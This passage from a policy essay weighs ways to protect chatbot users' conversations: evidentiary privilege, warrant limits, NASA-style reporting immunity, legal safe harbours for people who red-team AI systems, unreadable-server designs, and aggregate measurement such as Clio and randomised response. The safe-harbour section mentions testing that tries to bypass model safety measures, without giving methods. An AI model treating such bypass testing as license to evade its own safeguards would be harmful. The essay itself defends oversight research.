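| One in ten, no harm | 31.9% |
| One in ten, with harm | 24.0% |

Figures from Couper and colleagues suggest that the odds of disclosure matter once people have a harm in mind, although the researchers conclude that people respond to the harm and ignore the odds. Describing the harm made almost no difference to people's willingness to take part when the chance of disclosure was one in a million, but lowered it by nearly eight percentage points when the chance was one in ten. The gap between these effects is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If people did ignore the odds, reforms that lower the odds of disclosure would be less likely to work, and the simple model in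 which the waiter multiplies his loss by its probability would be wrong.

If this carries over to chatbots, a protection that made the risk tiny might reassure a user who has read about somebody's messages being used in court. The subject of the questionnaire affected the return rate more than any statement about risk in the letters. Only 18% of people returned the questionnaire about money, compared with 41% for the one about leisure. Among people who replied, the warnings did not change how many questions they left blank.

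### How much evidence would courts lose?

A privilege has a drawback only if it hides evidence that a court would otherwise have seen. Roth and Wexler describe one defence of attorney-client privilege, that courts lose nothing because clients would not have made damaging admissions without it. This defence is weaker for chatbots, because many people already confide in them without any privilege. For example, the suspect in a recent Florida killing allegedly asked ChatGPT how to hide the crime.

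The balance depends on how many people currently keep quiet. In the experiment with teenagers, 61% were unwilling to talk without a promise, and a promise won over about one in eight of them. Suppose that 1,000 people have done something a court would want to know about, and 800 of them already tell a chatbot. A privilege that persuades one in eight of the rest would make 25 more people candid, while putting 800 existing conversations out of reach. Now suppose the subject is so frightening that only 200 already tell a chatbot. The same privilege would gain 100 candid users and hide 200 conversations. (These numbers are invented, and most of the conversations would never have mattered to a court.)

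This favours a narrow privilege over a general one, covering subjects on which people are already silent, such as abortion in states that ban it. But lawmakers can count benefits other than new candour. Roth and Wexler also describe a theory that bases privilege on dignity, holding that a person in legal trouble should have somebody safe to talk to. On that theory, the 800 people who already confide deserve protection too.

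A weak privilege also favours clients who can afford human help, whether from an interpreter, a paralegal or a forensic accountant. Curl and Kshirsagar note that law firms charge $100 to $200 an hour for paralegals and that forensic accountants charge $300 to $500.

### Stricter rules for warrants

EFF, the digital rights group, argues that the US Constitution already requires a warrant for chat logs, as it does for letters and emails. OpenAI demands a warrant for the content of conversations, so a strict warrant requirement would partly write its policy into law. That would still be useful because the Stored Communications Act may not cover ChatGPT, in which case users depend more heavily on the Constitution and the company's own promises.

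Protection against reverse warrants, which could expose everyone who typed a certain phrase, would be the larger change. EFF wants providers to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish how many demands they receive, counting bulk orders separately. Advance notice would let users challenge a demand, but it could also give guilty users time to destroy other evidence.

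A complete ban on reverse warrants would have prevented investigators from using a prompt to look for the administrator of the child abuse sites. Lawmakers could keep that option by allowing such warrants only when the prompt is distinctive enough to match a single account. This limit would still protect the daughter who asked about a double dose of heart tablets from a search for everyone in her city who had mentioned the drug.

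Warrant rules would not help a tenant whose landlord demands her AI conversations in a civil case. A privilege would, and it might also protect people with no part in a dispute, such as the users whose conversations publishers demanded in the copyright case against OpenAI. That demand grew from 20 million conversations to more than 100 million within three months, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*.

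### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead, through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System.

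A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. An analyst may phone her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it, removes identifying details from the report, and keeps no record of her name. The FAA cannot use the report to punish her unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake in some other way. But it will waive the fine or suspension if she filed her report within ten days, the mistake was not deliberate and involved no crime or accident, and she has had no other violation in the past five years. She can use the stamped strip to prove that she filed on time.

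The system has received roughly two million reports, and NASA has used them to warn about confusing charts, faulty equipment and badly marked runways. Nobody can say how many of the reports the immunity produced, because there was no comparison group and pilots also report out of concern for safety. The pilots' reluctance to report to the FAA is suggestive, but it is stronger evidence that the recipient mattered than that the waiver did. The reports are useful for revealing that a problem exists, but NASA warns that their number doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, since people choose whether to report.

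A similar body could take complaints about chatbots. The waiter could describe the bad tax advice he received, and the body could report the error to the provider without naming him. Immunity would be much harder to arrange. A pilot mainly fears a single regulator, which can promise not to punish her, but a chatbot user may fear the tax office, the police, a landlord or an employer, and nobody can promise immunity on behalf of them all. The overdose laws described earlier had this weakness too, since they did not protect callers from losing their homes or children.

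### Safe harbours for people who test AI systems

Researchers who look for faults in AI systems can break a provider's terms just by testing. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, for example, somebody has to ask it, and the terms usually forbid that. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports account suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied film stills and other protected work. Its terms included a warning to users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money by doing so: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

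Two American statutes add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. OpenAI has argued that The New York Times's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers responded by choosing milder subjects or testing text instead of images, and some shared their findings only with people they knew. This is a chilling effect on people whose job is to produce information for oversight. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the behaviour is, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

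The 2024 paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its system in good faith, reported faults promptly and respected other people's privacy. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their policies. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance.

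Someone making abusive images could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards, and that illegal acts would never qualify. That is reasonable, but honest testers could not be sure beforehand that they were protected. Advance approval solves this for people at universities but does little for an independent artist.

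The safe harbours would cover only civil claims by the company. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test, and a company cannot exempt anyone from criminal law. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urged policymakers to support such protections, noting that Congress had encouraged them for security research but not yet for research on AI safety.

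OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by several of the researchers behind the proposal, concluded that none of the seven developers they had reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

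In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outside testers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A business that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue, to waive conflicting terms, and to support the tester if someone else sues. The safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, which older security policies often left out. It applies only to systems that the business owns or controls, so a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model cannot make the promise for that company.

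Governments have done less. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop, in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". In October 2024, the US Copyright Office advised against exempting AI testers from the law on breaking technical locks, reasoning that their difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over accounts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. That helps evaluators whom a company has invited, but it would not have helped the Midjourney artist, who had no invitation.

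### Chats that the provider cannot read

If a provider cannot read a conversation, it cannot hand over the text, report it to the police or lose it to hackers. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes a WhatsApp mode, introduced on 13 May 2026, in which Meta cannot read users' conversations with its chatbot. Apple has used a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024.

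Both rely on protected hardware. Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the provider, but the server must decrypt it before a model can answer, and the company could then copy it. Meta uses a trusted execution environment, in which the processor keeps part of the server's memory locked away from the rest of the machine and from the staff who run it. Before sending the message, the user's phone requests a signed statement of exactly which software the hardware is running. If the phone accepts that version, it encrypts the message so that only the protected area can open it. The model writes its answer there, the hardware encrypts the answer for the phone, and the system keeps no copy.

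The user still has to trust the hardware's maker and whoever checked the software. Researchers have repeatedly broken into such hardware in laboratories. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that a copy may remain on the user's phone, that memory features and outside tools can carry information out of the protected area, and that a company could weaken the system later. Agents found Heppner's documents by searching his home, so making the server unreadable would not have helped him.

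Christakis's proposal, Sealed Mode, is less absolute. It would be a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for subjects such as health. Christakis lists six protections:

- no training on the conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions
- a separate memory that the user can see and delete
- no advertising
- rapid deletion by default
- staff access only in exceptional cases, with a record of each one
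- strict controls and independent reviews of who has access

Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could remember a patient's history from one week to the next. It could use protected hardware, but a version that gives staff emergency access would also leave something a court could demand. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* acknowledges that its recommendations still need testing.

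There is little evidence that unreadable chats would make people more candid. The forgetful chatbot described earlier did not clearly make people more honest, and few people in the survey of privacy controls had used local-only processing. Most people will see protected hardware as another promise from a technology company.

If providers could not read chats, they would also lose most of the oversight signals that candour was supposed to supply. The waiter might describe his whole situation and receive dangerous advice, and the provider would learn nothing from it. No staff member could have noticed the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI if his chats had been unreadable. The chatbot could still refuse to help him or urge him to call a crisis line, but it could not involve anyone else. People harmed by a chatbot would find it harder to sue, because the only copy of the conversation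 might be on the user's phone.

Engineers could put a misuse scanner inside the protected area that sends out a warning when it finds a serious threat. Users would then have to trust the scanner instead of the staff. If the scanner could release the text of a conversation, a government could press the company to make it look for other things.

### Measuring harm without reading conversations

Providers can recover some of the lost information by studying groups of users. Anthropic published one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups too small to hide an individual, and gives each remaining group a short description. An analyst might see that several thousand people had asked about combining two drugs, without seeing any of their messages. In a test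 on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for, much as pilots' reports do. But it protects users more from curious staff than from courts, because Anthropic still holds the original conversations. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, authorised staff can also trace results back to accounts. The minimum group size that hides individuals also hides rare harms. Clio can only summarise what people type, so it has the selection bias described earlier.

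Randomised response adds random noise to each answer before the provider collects it. The American economist Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose a provider wants to know how many users have described taking a dangerous combination of drugs. Software on each user's phone works out the true yes-or-no answer. It sends that answer 75% of the time and the result of a virtual coin flip the other 25%. The provider never learns which of the two it received.

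If the true share is p, the share of phones that send "yes" is

0.75 × p + 0.25 × 0.5

Suppose 14% of phones send "yes". The coin accounts for 12.5 percentage points, and dividing the remaining 1.5 by 0.75 gives a true share of 2%. Among 10,000 phones, 200 belong to people who have described the combination. About 150 of those send a truthful "yes", and coin flips produce about 1,250 more from all users, for a total of 1,400.

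This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 phones, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way, compared with 0.3 if every phone sent a true answer. To match that precision, the provider would need about 11 times as many phones. A million phones would bring the margin down to 0.09 points, which is good enough for a harm that affects 2% of users. But OpenAI's researchers wanted to detect misbehaviour in 3 conversations out of 100,000. To distinguish a harm affecting that share of users from zero, a provider would need answers from about 830 million phones, roughly the number of people who use ChatGPT.

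The provider must also choose its question in advance, so it cannot discover a harm it has not imagined. It also cannot keep asking for fresh answers, because two weeks of daily answers would usually expose the user. The phone would send "yes" on about seven days out of eight if the true answer was yes, and on about one day out of eight if it was no.

Randomised response could also count the people whom conversation logs miss. A chatbot could ask users whether they had held back a question that month for fear of legal trouble, and their phones could scramble the replies in the same way. Survey respondents have generally admitted to somewhat more with this method than when asked directly, although some still lie. Users would have to believe that their phones were scrambling their answers.

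The provider cannot identify a person in danger from either the 14% or the 2%. Of the 1,400 phones that send "yes", only about 175 belong to people who have described the dangerous combination. Another 25 such people send "no" because of the coin. Contacting everyone who had sent "yes" would alarm seven other people for every one the provider was looking for, and would destroy the deniability that let them answer. If the provider contacted nobody, it would know that about 200 of its users might be poisoning themselves but could not tell who they were.
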